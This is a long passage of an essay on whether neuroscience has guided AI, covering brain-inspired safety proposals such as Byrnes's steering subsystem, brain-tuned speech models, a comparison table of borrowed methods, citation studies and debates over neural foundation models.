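When Mineault and colleagues revised the roadmap in 2025, Anthony Zador joined them and added an eighth proposal, an "evolutionary curriculum". AI systems would learn abilities in roughly the order animals evolved them, starting with movement and ending with social life and language. Zador compares this to domestication. People could tame dogs because dogs already had social instincts similar to ours, and he expects an AI with a similar history to be easier to align with human values.

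He also argues that stages make a good solution easier to find. Suppose a solution depends on 20 yes-or-no choices, and the learner finds out only at the end whether it chose correctly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to try. With four evenly spaced checkpoints, there are five searches of 2⁴ = 16 combinations, or 80 in all. But this works only if the designers know where the checkpoints are, and it is unclear which steps in evolution lead towards safe behaviour.

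### A learner and its teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a more detailed theory of motivation. In a series of blog posts, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and most of the striatum, and he estimates that it makes up about 96% of the brain. It starts out much like an untrained network and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep regions that control basic drives such as hunger and fear. Its circuits are specified mostly by the genome and change little with experience. They supply the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

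Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research, a co-author of the roadmap, defends this theory in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He writes that AI depends on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. An animal cannot learn to survive by being rewarded for survival, because the reward would come too late to teach it anything. Evolution therefore had to reward things that help along the way, such as warmth, play and company. Marblestone thinks different rewards explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

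The title is a response to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", a 2019 argument that general methods that use a lot of computing power beat hand-crafted designs. Marblestone accepts that this was true of architectures, but he thinks engineers can still learn something from the brain about what to train for.

Byrnes's theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas that a person learns. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed, but the hypothalamus has no concept of a scientist, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent one. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains "Thought Assessors", circuits that each learn to predict one upcoming signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal to laugh. Each assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Connections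 that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.

Byrnes's account does not require a particular formula, but a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how this could work:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
change in w = k · (signal − prediction) · x

Let x₁ be 1 when a child recognises friendly teasing, and x₂ be 1 when she is in the kitchen. The signal is 1 when her innate circuits make her laugh. Both weights start at 0, and k is 0.5. Her brother teases her in the kitchen and she laughs, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.5. Later she is alone in the kitchen and does not laugh. The prediction is 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the weight for the kitchen falls to 0.25. Then her brother teases her in the garden and she laughs, which raises the weight for teasing to 0.75. With more experience, the weight for teasing approaches 1 and the weight for the kitchen approaches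 0.

The assessor has now linked a learned concept to an innate reaction, although the innate circuits do not represent teasing. According to Byrnes, those circuits respond to mild signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling or a play fight. Assessors extend the reaction to jokes and awkward silences. He suggests that the brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

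For AI safety, the important question is which innate circuits produce compassion, guilt and the wish to cooperate. According to Mineault and colleagues, Byrnes would identify these drives, "make some edits, and then install those 'innate drives' into our AGIs" (artificial general intelligences, or AI with broad, human-like abilities). A later revision of his series made designing reward functions a priority alongside studying human social instincts, according to a summary attached to *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*.

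### Evidence for the theory

In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone sees this as support for Byrnes's view, because a general learning system can repeat a simple design while built-in instincts need specialised parts. However, these regions also regulate functions such as hormones and breathing, which may need many cell types whether or not the regions train the cortex.

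Other experiments show that innate circuits can create social desires, at least in rodents. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified hypothalamic neurons that make isolation unpleasant for mice and increase their social contact afterwards. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a different hypothalamic circuit that controls mating by combining signals of an animal's drive and its contact with others.

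Songbirds provide better evidence that the brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises its own version thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons become more active when a note is closer to the memorised song than expected and less active when it is further away. The bird needs no food or other outside reward. The same circuits suppress these error signals when it sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. This fits the idea of many separate training signals.

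The Thought Assessors are still a prediction. Byrnes expects most of them to be in the extended striatum, but Marblestone concedes that neither the anatomy nor the algorithm is fully worked out. He writes that testing the details without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition", and he expects the mapping and follow-up work to take more than a few years. Least is known about the instincts that matter most to safety. Circuits for loneliness and mating in mice do not explain human compassion, which also depends on who is suffering. People may feel sad when a friend cries and pleased when a rival does.

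### Measuring what the brain rewards

Copying human rewards would require knowing what they are. Mineault and colleagues point out that these rewards are internal, have many components and change over a lifetime, unlike the fixed scores that engineers usually give to learning programs. Many are also homeostatic, meaning they shrink as a need is met.

In a simple model of a homeostatic drive, the reward for drinking is the amount by which a drink brings an animal closer to its ideal level of water. If the animal is 6 units short, a drink of 3 units earns a reward of 3. If it is only 1 unit short, the same drink takes it 2 units past the ideal, and the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. Mineault and colleagues apply this to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. A machine with homeostatic drives would get less and less reward from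 each additional paperclip and might stop. But they note that not all human rewards fade this way. Food never becomes entirely unrewarding, since the body can store fat, and money may use the same pathways.

One way to measure rewards is to work backwards from dopamine. Rearranging the temporal-difference formula gives

r = δ + V(current) − γV(next)

Researchers could record the error δ, but they would also need to know the values V. Namboodiri's group argues that dopamine does not signal this error, and if they are right, the method fails. Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers rewards from behaviour. But different rewards can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone who refuses cake may dislike it or be on a diet. This approach therefore needs assumptions about how rational people are, and so far it works only on small problems.

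Researchers can also train networks on different goals and see which network best matches brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues doubt that current tests can identify the brain's goals this way. They cite a study in which networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English matched English speakers' brain responses equally well. They also found that Brain-Score results on nine sets of visual recordings had barely changed in six years.

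### Fine-tuning on brain scans

Researchers can fine-tune a model on brain recordings without identifying the brain's goals. Engineers already train models on what people write and choose, but those data show only the outcome of a person's thinking. Mineault and colleagues hope brain data will also carry information about the process. They think it could help most with things that people find hard to explain or may hide, such as social intuition or an intention to deceive.

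The clearest results so far come from speech. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 27 podcast stories, 6.4 hours in all. They started with three models already trained on large amounts of audio, each with about 90 million weights: Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper, the part that processes the sound.

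For each scan, the researchers gave the model the preceding 16 seconds of audio and averaged its outputs. A new layer used this average to predict the activity of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels, with an allowance for the delay in blood flow. Backpropagation then adjusted the new layer and the model's transformer layers to reduce

error = Σ (predicted activity − recorded activity)²

They trained a separate version for each listener on 24 stories, used two more to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining story.

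After this "brain-tuning", Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT matched activity in the higher language regions about 30% better. Whisper did not improve significantly there, and no model improved in the primary auditory regions, which process more basic features of sound.

Moussa and colleagues checked whether any extra training would have had the same effect. Tuning made the models match the language regions less well when they paired the audio with scans from the wrong parts of the recording, or replaced the scans with the internal activity of a much larger Whisper model. Further training on the stories' audio alone barely changed performance on other tasks. So the gain in brain match seems to depend on using scans that match the audio, although the test used only one story.

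They also estimated how much of each match came from simple properties of speech, such as its sound frequencies or its sequence of phonemes (speech sounds). For each property, they removed everything in the model's activity that the property could predict, then measured the match again. If the match falls from 0.4 to 0.3, for example, the property accounts for (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4 = 25% of it. After tuning, this share was lower in the language regions for all three models.

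The tuned models did better on five of six other tasks, including speech recognition and identifying words. The exception was recognising emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. Moussa and colleagues conclude that brain-tuning improved the models' understanding of meaning, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for better performance. The largest gains were in classifying types of sentence and identifying phonemes, and identifying phonemes does not obviously require understanding. Whisper also improved substantially on the tasks, although its overall match to the language regions had not.

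There is less evidence for models that process text. In 2019 Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, on recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. This improved its predictions of brain activity without harming its performance on language tasks. In the experiment closest to AI safety, researchers fine-tuned large language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have had too little data. In their 2025 revision, they wrote that nobody had yet clearly shown a benefit directly relevant to safety.

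### Actions, parts and memories

Rajesh Rao, whose 1999 model with Dana Ballard described vision as prediction, has a different proposal. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, published in December 2025, he and four colleagues at the University of Washington accept that language models resemble the predictive brain in one way, since they learn by predicting what comes next. They think the models lack three other things that brains have:

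- actions that are closely connected to the system's predictions
- compositional structure, which means building complex ideas from simpler, reusable parts
- episodic memory, the memory of particular events

As an example for actions, they note that a language model can write that an avocado is soft, but has never pressed one and felt it give. They argue that people can reject many false ideas because they have learned how the world responds to their actions, and that a model without this experience is more likely to make things up.

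In their design, one set of networks predicts what will happen next from the current state and an action. A separate set, the policy networks, chooses the actions, which can include using a tool, searching memory or simulating a step in advance. The predicting networks receive a copy of each choice, much as the brain's movement areas send the rest of the cortex a signal about a coming movement. Both sets work at several levels, from details to general plans. The researchers expect this structure to make a model easier to interpret, and they think control over its actions could give it the sense of responsibility that current models lack.

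These are reasons to try the design, not evidence that it is safer. Earlier versions of the theory worked on tasks such as navigation and learning the parts of objects, which do not test safety. Part of the case against current models is also out of date. Rao and colleagues cited poor results on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign that step-by-step reasoning generalises badly, but later models have improved greatly on that benchmark.

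### Objections and replies

One objection to these proposals is that people are often cruel, biased and deceptive. Mineault and colleagues agree that a faithful copy of a brain would reproduce its flaws, and that even copying an exemplary person would raise hard questions. Identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy might not behave like the original. They instead propose copying only selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation, and Byrnes wants to edit human drives before building them into an AI. This is a reasonable reply, but researchers would need to know which circuits produce which motives, and whether they can remove one without disturbing another.

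That knowledge is a long way off. Mineault and colleagues extrapolate that mapping the wiring of one human brain with current electron microscopy would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion, mostly because people have to check the results. Newer methods that label each cell with its own molecular barcode might greatly reduce the cost. But a wiring diagram usually doesn't show how strong the connections are or the rules by which they change. Byrnes's plan doesn't need a full map, because he thinks researchers can set aside most of what the adult cortex has learned and study the much smaller steering subsystem.

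Brain data are also scarce. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of recordings in public archives, across all species and methods, while Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Each hour of scanning carries little information. They report that the best fMRI system for decoding text extracts about 7 bits per second. At that rate, 6.4 hours of scanning would yield about 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes, roughly 3,000 words of plain text.

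Decoding rates may understate what a model can learn from a scan. Moussa and colleagues got measurable gains from less than 0.7% as much audio as the original training used. Mineault and colleagues argue that brain data would be worth collecting if they were cheaper per bit than behaviour, or if they revealed something that behaviour does not. But recordings that reveal hidden intentions threaten privacy. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* (2024) reports that participants in a workshop that November wanted ethical frameworks for such risks to develop alongside the technology.

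Studying the brain could also advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. Mineault and colleagues prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capabilities. But the 2026 workshop report by Zador and colleagues presents brain research mainly as a way to fix gaps in capability, such as AI's inability to interact with the physical world and its heavy use of energy and data. The benefits of brain-tuning so far have also been better scores on ordinary tasks. Rao's proposal would give models more ability to act, and the roadmap treats autonomous systems as the main long-term risk.

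Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. Discoveries about the learning subsystem would probably make AI more capable, whereas discoveries about the steering subsystem bear more on an AI's motivations. But studying the steering subsystem could also lead to better training signals, which could help AI learn faster if Marblestone is right that training signals are the part of AI that researchers understand least.

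The last objection is that today's leading models do not work like brains, so lessons from the brain may not apply to them. In a talk published as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series #1*, Byrnes replied that researchers should plan for any plausible path to AGI, and that he thinks a brain-like system is very likely. He does not expect large language models to reach AGI. He expects developers to build systems that learn continuously, plan with an internal model of the world, and have a built-in source of reward.

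Marblestone concedes that if large language models get there without these features, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. Rapid progress since then has made that possibility harder to dismiss. Developers already use reinforcement learning to shape how language models behave, so research into which rewards produce considerate behaviour could still help them. But they would first need evidence that a reward that works in a brain has a similar effect on a language model, and the fine-tuning experiments do not test this.

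## How the cases compare

The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each method. A dash means the builders took nothing from brain research, so there is no borrowed part to test. "Built in" means the builders fitted the system to brain data, so a match with the brain is expected.

| Method | Finding first? | Builders knew it and said so? | Borrowed part does the work? | Later explained brain data? |
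| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes, except the all-or-none output | Yes, as the unit of later models |
| Backpropagation | No | — | — | Disputed |
| Local filters, pooling and feature hierarchy | Yes for the cells, but the wiring was a guess | Yes | Yes, most clearly when data are scarce | Partly |
| Shared filters | No | — | — | Doubtful |
| Temporal-difference learning | Yes, from animal behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, but now contested |
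| Distributional reinforcement learning | No | — | — | Yes, in mice |
| Experience replay | Only a hint, in 1989 | Yes, alongside an engineering source | Replay helps, but it has substitutes | Partly |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear evidence |
| Networks with grid-like units | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Disputed |
| Transformer attention | Yes, but unused | No | — | Predicts language areas, explanation disputed |
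| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Weak correlation only |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes, by way of a 1996 theory | Yes | Early attempts only |
| Networks trained to match mouse responses | Yes | Yes | Less than half of the gain against attacks | Built in |
| VOneNet | Yes | Yes | The noise does, the exact monkey filters hardly | Built in |
| Brain-tuned speech models | Recordings, not a finding | Yes | Yes | Built in |

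Five of the fifteen rows have a yes for each of the first three questions, with small reservations: the artificial neuron, the layered design of convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning, elastic weight consolidation and sparse autoencoders. Temporal-difference learning came from experiments on behaviour, and sparse autoencoders came from a theory about recordings. The other three came fairly directly from findings about nerve cells.

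### Old findings and broad ideas

Most of the clear borrowings took a long time to become useful in AI. Hubel and Wiesel published their first cat recordings in 1959, Fukushima built the neocognitron in 1980, and AlexNet's success convinced the field in 2012, 53 years after the recordings. Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to photographs 27 years before Anthropic applied it to a language model. Elastic weight consolidation is the exception, since it came within about seven years of the experiments on mouse synapses that inspired it.

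If delays of two or three decades are normal, nobody can yet judge how much the neuroscience of the 2010s will matter to AI. This supports Zador's side of the argument about funding, but it also makes his forecast hard to refute, because a supporter can always say that the findings need another ten years.

The borrowings from neuroscience that lasted were usually simple, general ideas, such as building complex features out of simpler ones or learning from surprise. More exact borrowings did worse. Other engineers dropped AlexNet's version of lateral inhibition within two years. VOneNet resisted adversarial attacks just as well without the filter settings its builders had copied from monkeys, and the supposedly brain-like training shortcut in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model probably made it worse.

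The cases make it hard to settle whether neuroscience guided AI or followed it. An odd detail that no engineer would have chosen but that turned out to be essential would be nearly conclusive evidence of influence from the brain, and the cases contain almost nothing of that kind. The broad ideas did turn out to be useful, but they are also the ones engineers could most easily have come up with on their own.

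The tests behind the fourth column are also uneven. Researchers could examine the Hierarchical Reasoning Model part by part within two months because the company had released its code. The evidence for the artificial neuron is that engineers have kept weighted sums for some 80 years while changing nearly everything around them. That is a severe test in its own way, but many people had time to improve the idea. A new idea that fails in its first version might do better in a later one.

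### Credit, then and later

Neuroscience sometimes received credit when the work was done. According to an essay in The Transmitter, John von Neumann's 1945 report on EDVAC, which set out the first computer architecture, devoted a chapter to whether the machine was sufficiently brain-like. The only work the report cited was McCulloch and Pitts's paper. This influence extended beyond AI to the design of computers.

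In other cases, neuroscience received credit only later, and some of that credit was deserved. LeCun's group did not cite Hubel and Wiesel in 1989, but LeCun later acknowledged their influence. The credit for attention has no such support, because the people who built it described a different source. The National Academies' workshop report *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) is better supported when it traces the brain's influence on machine learning from the perceptron to convolutional networks.

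People also have reasons to exaggerate. In *The relative importance of existing insights extracted from neuroscience*, a forum discussion, one commenter argued that the AI industry is now so large that neuroscientists stand to gain a lot by attaching their field to it, and that readers should expect more attempts to persuade them. AI companies have the same incentive, though it doesn't show whether a particular claim is true. Sapient Intelligence got a lot of attention for a puzzle solver that it presented as brain-inspired.

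### What citations record

Citations can be used to look for influence without relying on anyone's account of it. Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, used them in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection between the fields is growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers borrow from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles". He still regards the brain as the only known system with general intelligence, and wants the two fields to widen the connection.

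His result fits the table. Hebb's rule and the hierarchy of visual features are classical concepts. The classifiers and pattern-finding programs that neuroscientists use to process recordings are tools, and a laboratory can use them without taking a position on how the brain works.

Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, searched for AI keywords in the titles and abstracts of 855,691 papers that 421 neuroscience journals published between 1970 and 2020. He found them in 26,374 papers, or about 3%. He then used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, placed papers with similar content close together on a map, divided the map into nine regions and followed the citations between them.

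AI and neuroscience kept growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases since the 1990s, but AI methods from one subfield mostly stayed there. Fontaine's method suits studying how AI entered neuroscience. It reveals little about how neuroscience entered AI, because he left out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their work. He also left out papers with fewer than ten citations, so the ideas that nobody took up are missing.

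The Transmitter published two commentaries on Duarte's analysis. One argues that citation graphs may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and that it can be traced less quantitatively through the people who carried ideas between the fields. Many people did this. David Rumelhart was a psychologist, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton both took first degrees in psychology, and Hassabis did his doctorate on the hippocampus. Ideas also moved from machine learning to neuroscience. On the Brain Inspired panel, Pouget said he belongs to a generation of neuroscientists who "grew up" at NeurIPS, now the largest machine learning conference, and learned the field's theoretical ideas there. People rarely cite what they learned as students, so citation counts will miss much of this influence.

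The commentary is probably right that citations understate the influence, but a person's training shows only that they could have used an idea. Rumelhart and Hinton knew a lot of psychology, but the method they made famous in 1986 was an application of the chain rule. Anyone tracing influence through people needs further evidence for each idea, such as a letter, a draft or a recollection like Bahdanau's email about attention, in which he traced the idea to schoolwork.

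According to the other commentary, the rising absolute number of neuro-inspired AI papers is a substantial footprint. Whether that answers Duarte depends on whether the question is about the number of such papers or their share of the field. Suppose, with invented figures, that neuro-inspired papers rise from 100 to 300 a year while all AI papers rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Neuro-inspired work has tripled, which is good for those ideas, but its share of the field has fallen from 1% to 0.3%. For judging whether AI's progress depends on neuroscience, the share matters more than the count, and whether any of those papers changed the systems people use matters more still.

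Publication counts can also be a misleading measure of influence. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research output, authors in India contributed to 3,993 English-language articles on AI and neuroscience from 2019 to 2024, and authors in the United States contributed to 2,868. The American articles averaged 25.6 citations and the Indian articles 13.4, but India's output grew much faster, so its articles have probably had less time to be cited.

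The same commentary adds that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. This resemblance could support convergence, but without dates and documents it can't show that either field borrowed from the other.

David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist with an appointment at Stanford, has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), The Transmitter's interview with him, describes two fields whose paths have diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal something to AI in the long term. That agrees with Pouget about the present and is compatible with Zador's hope. Sussillo's career is an example of influence through people that a citation graph would miss, although his work at these labs doesn't show what their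 products took from neuroscience.

### Forgotten failures

The table contains mostly famous cases, and methods usually become famous by working, so five clear borrowings out of fifteen is not a success rate. Estimating one would require counts of the ideas that researchers tried and gave up, both from neuroscience and from elsewhere, and nobody has these figures. If 5 of 100 ideas from neuroscience and 50 of 1,000 from mathematics and engineering had succeeded, the two sources would have the same success rate, though a history of the successes would make mathematics and engineering look ten times as important. If the same 5 successes had come from only 20 neuroscience ideas, the success rate for neuroscience would be five times that for mathematics and engineering.

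Some ideas drawn from neuroscience have failed. In 2017 Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Hinton published capsule networks, in which small groups of units represent an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Hinton had compared capsules to minicolumns, the narrow vertical groups of neurons in the cortex, and thought that pooling in convolutional networks discarded information that human vision keeps. Capsule networks did very well on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, their error rate was 10.6%, about the same as that of convolutional networks when researchers first tried them on it years earlier. Capsule networks never displaced convolutional networks or transformers, and histories of neuroscience's influence on AI seldom mention them.

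One remedy is to write predictions down in advance. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) checks a 2014 book of essays on where neuroscience was heading, whose contributors had invited readers to do so a decade later. Mineault concluded that neuroscientists are very bad at predicting exponential technology. He also found that projects to build new tools had been useful even where the proposed method failed, because they had shown that a capability was worth having. Hassabis and colleagues' 2017 forecast that neuroscience would become indispensable to AI can be checked the same way. So far it looks poor, since by 2024 Stachenfeld, at the same company, was describing a shrinking role for neuroscience.

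### History without neuroscience

Even when records show that AI researchers borrowed an idea from neuroscience, they might have reached it anyway. Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without Hubel and Wiesel's research, so the closest substitute is to look for people who reached the same idea without drawing on neuroscience.

For several methods, people working outside neuroscience already had the key ideas. Kelley and Bryson worked out the mathematics of backpropagation in control engineering, Samuel arrived at the central idea of temporal-difference learning through his work on checkers, and Schmidhuber developed networks that operate at several speeds decades before the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In these cases, removing neuroscience would probably have changed little, or only the date when the method appeared.

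The layered design of convolutional networks is harder to imagine without neuroscience. Engineers were already sliding small edge filters over images in the 1960s, so the idea of a shared filter did not depend on research into cat vision. But stacking feature detectors and pooling layers, so that tolerance to position grows with depth, came into AI through Fukushima, who drew on the wiring scheme Hubel and Wiesel proposed in 1962. No independent invention of this design is as well documented. An engineer might still have found it in the 1990s, but a head start of a decade or more would be a real contribution, and the table has no column for it.

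The thought experiment barely works for the artificial neuron. Statisticians were fitting weighted sums long before 1943, and passing a weighted sum through a curve is a small further step. The brain gave researchers a reason to connect thousands of these units and expect intelligence to result. Hinton has often cited the brain as his reason for continuing to work on neural networks through decades when other methods did better. That influence would not show up in an ablation, but the later history might have been very different if he and a few others had given up.

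### What after-the-fact explanation is worth

A yes in the table's last column does not support the claim that neuroscience guided AI, but it may matter a great deal to neuroscience. Mesa (2026) reports in *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* that several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks will keep getting better at modelling brains as they train on more brain data, just as language models improved with more text. Such networks are called foundation models because one large model serves many purposes. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents one that predicts how a person's brain will respond to almost any sight or sound, and offers it as a way to test theories without human subjects.

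In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, the lead author of the safety roadmap, debated these models in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They discussed whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether explaining it requires modelling the body.

Part of the doubt about explanation is that the models themselves are poorly understood. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models at Brown University, said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026). The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* attributes the feeling of understanding to being able to run a theory through mentally. People can do this with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which describes a nerve cell's spike with only four variables,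 but a large network doesn't have to be so compact. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* raises the same worry, that nobody may be able to reduce the models to something like Newton's laws, which a child can use to see why pulling in their arms makes a spinning chair turn faster.

The black-box objection is too strong. Researchers can experiment on a network far more easily than on a brain, so studying the network instead does make the problem easier, provided they check the answer in the animal. In 2013 Valerio Mante, Sussillo, Krishna Shenoy and William Newsome showed how this can work. Their monkeys judged either the motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue. The prefrontal cortex, an area involved in decisions, received both kinds of information even when only one mattered. The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task and analysed how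 it worked. They found that its own activity over time could select the relevant input without first filtering out the other, which gave them a specific mechanism to look for in the monkey.

However, researchers could reverse-engineer that network because it was small and trained on a single task. Whether anyone can do the same with a model the size of TRIBE v2 is an open question, and the difficulty researchers have had interpreting large models is not encouraging.

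The argument about the body starts from the fact that a brain receives input only through sense organs and acts only through muscles and other actuators. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* concludes that the body's mechanics are part of how the brain functions, and that neuroscientists often neglect this when they study higher abilities. For example, the same burst from a motor neuron moves a bent leg and a straight leg differently. A model could predict the burst perfectly without containing anything about what the burst is for. This objection seems strongest for movement and weaker for questions such as how the visual cortex distinguishes a cat from a car.

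Better experiments may be more useful here than better scores. Two models that both predict about 20 spikes for nearly every ordinary photograph will score equally well, however different they are inside. If researchers find an image for which one predicts 10 spikes and the other 40, a single recording can count strongly against one of them. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Columbia neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte argues for provoking such disagreements. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, accepts that engineers did not build language models to explain the brain, and proposes perturbing and evolving them as biologists do with laboratory animals, for example through brain-tuning.

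### The brain as a check

Gershman's advice to look for convergence, which *The promise of NeuroAI* passes on with approval, raises the question of how much a match should count. That depends on how easily it could have come about by accident. Bayes' rule puts this as

new odds = old odds × P(match, if the brain uses the algorithm) / P(match, if it does not)

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that the brain uses some algorithm, which is odds of 0.25. A loose similarity might appear 90% of the time if the brain uses it and 60% of the time if it doesn't. Finding that similarity raises the odds to 0.25 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, or a 27% chance, so it is weak evidence. If the match is specific enough to appear only 10% of the time, instead of 60%, when the brain doesn't use the algorithm, the odds rise to 2.25, or a 69% chance. The pause in dopamine firing when an expected reward fails to come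 is a specific match of this kind. A high neural predictivity score is often closer to a loose similarity, since untrained transformers also got respectable scores.

Checking an algorithm against the brain is also only as reliable as the neuroscience. Between 1997 and 2022, most researchers would have called temporal-difference learning the best example of an algorithm confirmed by evidence from the brain. Work by Namboodiri's group has since made that less certain, though it doesn't change how well the algorithm works in machines.

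A mismatch with the brain should matter even less to an engineer. Neurons are slow, noisy and short of energy, and they can't copy a weight from one place to another. An algorithm can therefore work well on a graphics chip even if it doesn't suit a brain. Shared filters are one example, and backpropagation is probably another.

Hassabis and colleagues had a more practical use in mind. If the brain relies on an algorithm that performs badly in machines, they argued, engineers should keep working on it. The cases offer little support for this use. Temporal-difference learning and distributional reinforcement learning were already succeeding before anyone found signs of them in dopamine neurons, so the confirmation came too late to guide how much work went into them. Predictive coding fits the proposal better, since researchers have kept working on it largely because the brain might use it,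 but it has not yet produced a method that engineers prefer.

Neural networks as a whole may be the best example of such persistence. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, the example of the brain appeared to support them, although benchmark results did not, and the people who kept believing in them turned out to be right. But their belief rested on the well-known fact that brains work and are made of neurons, and did not depend on any particular finding.
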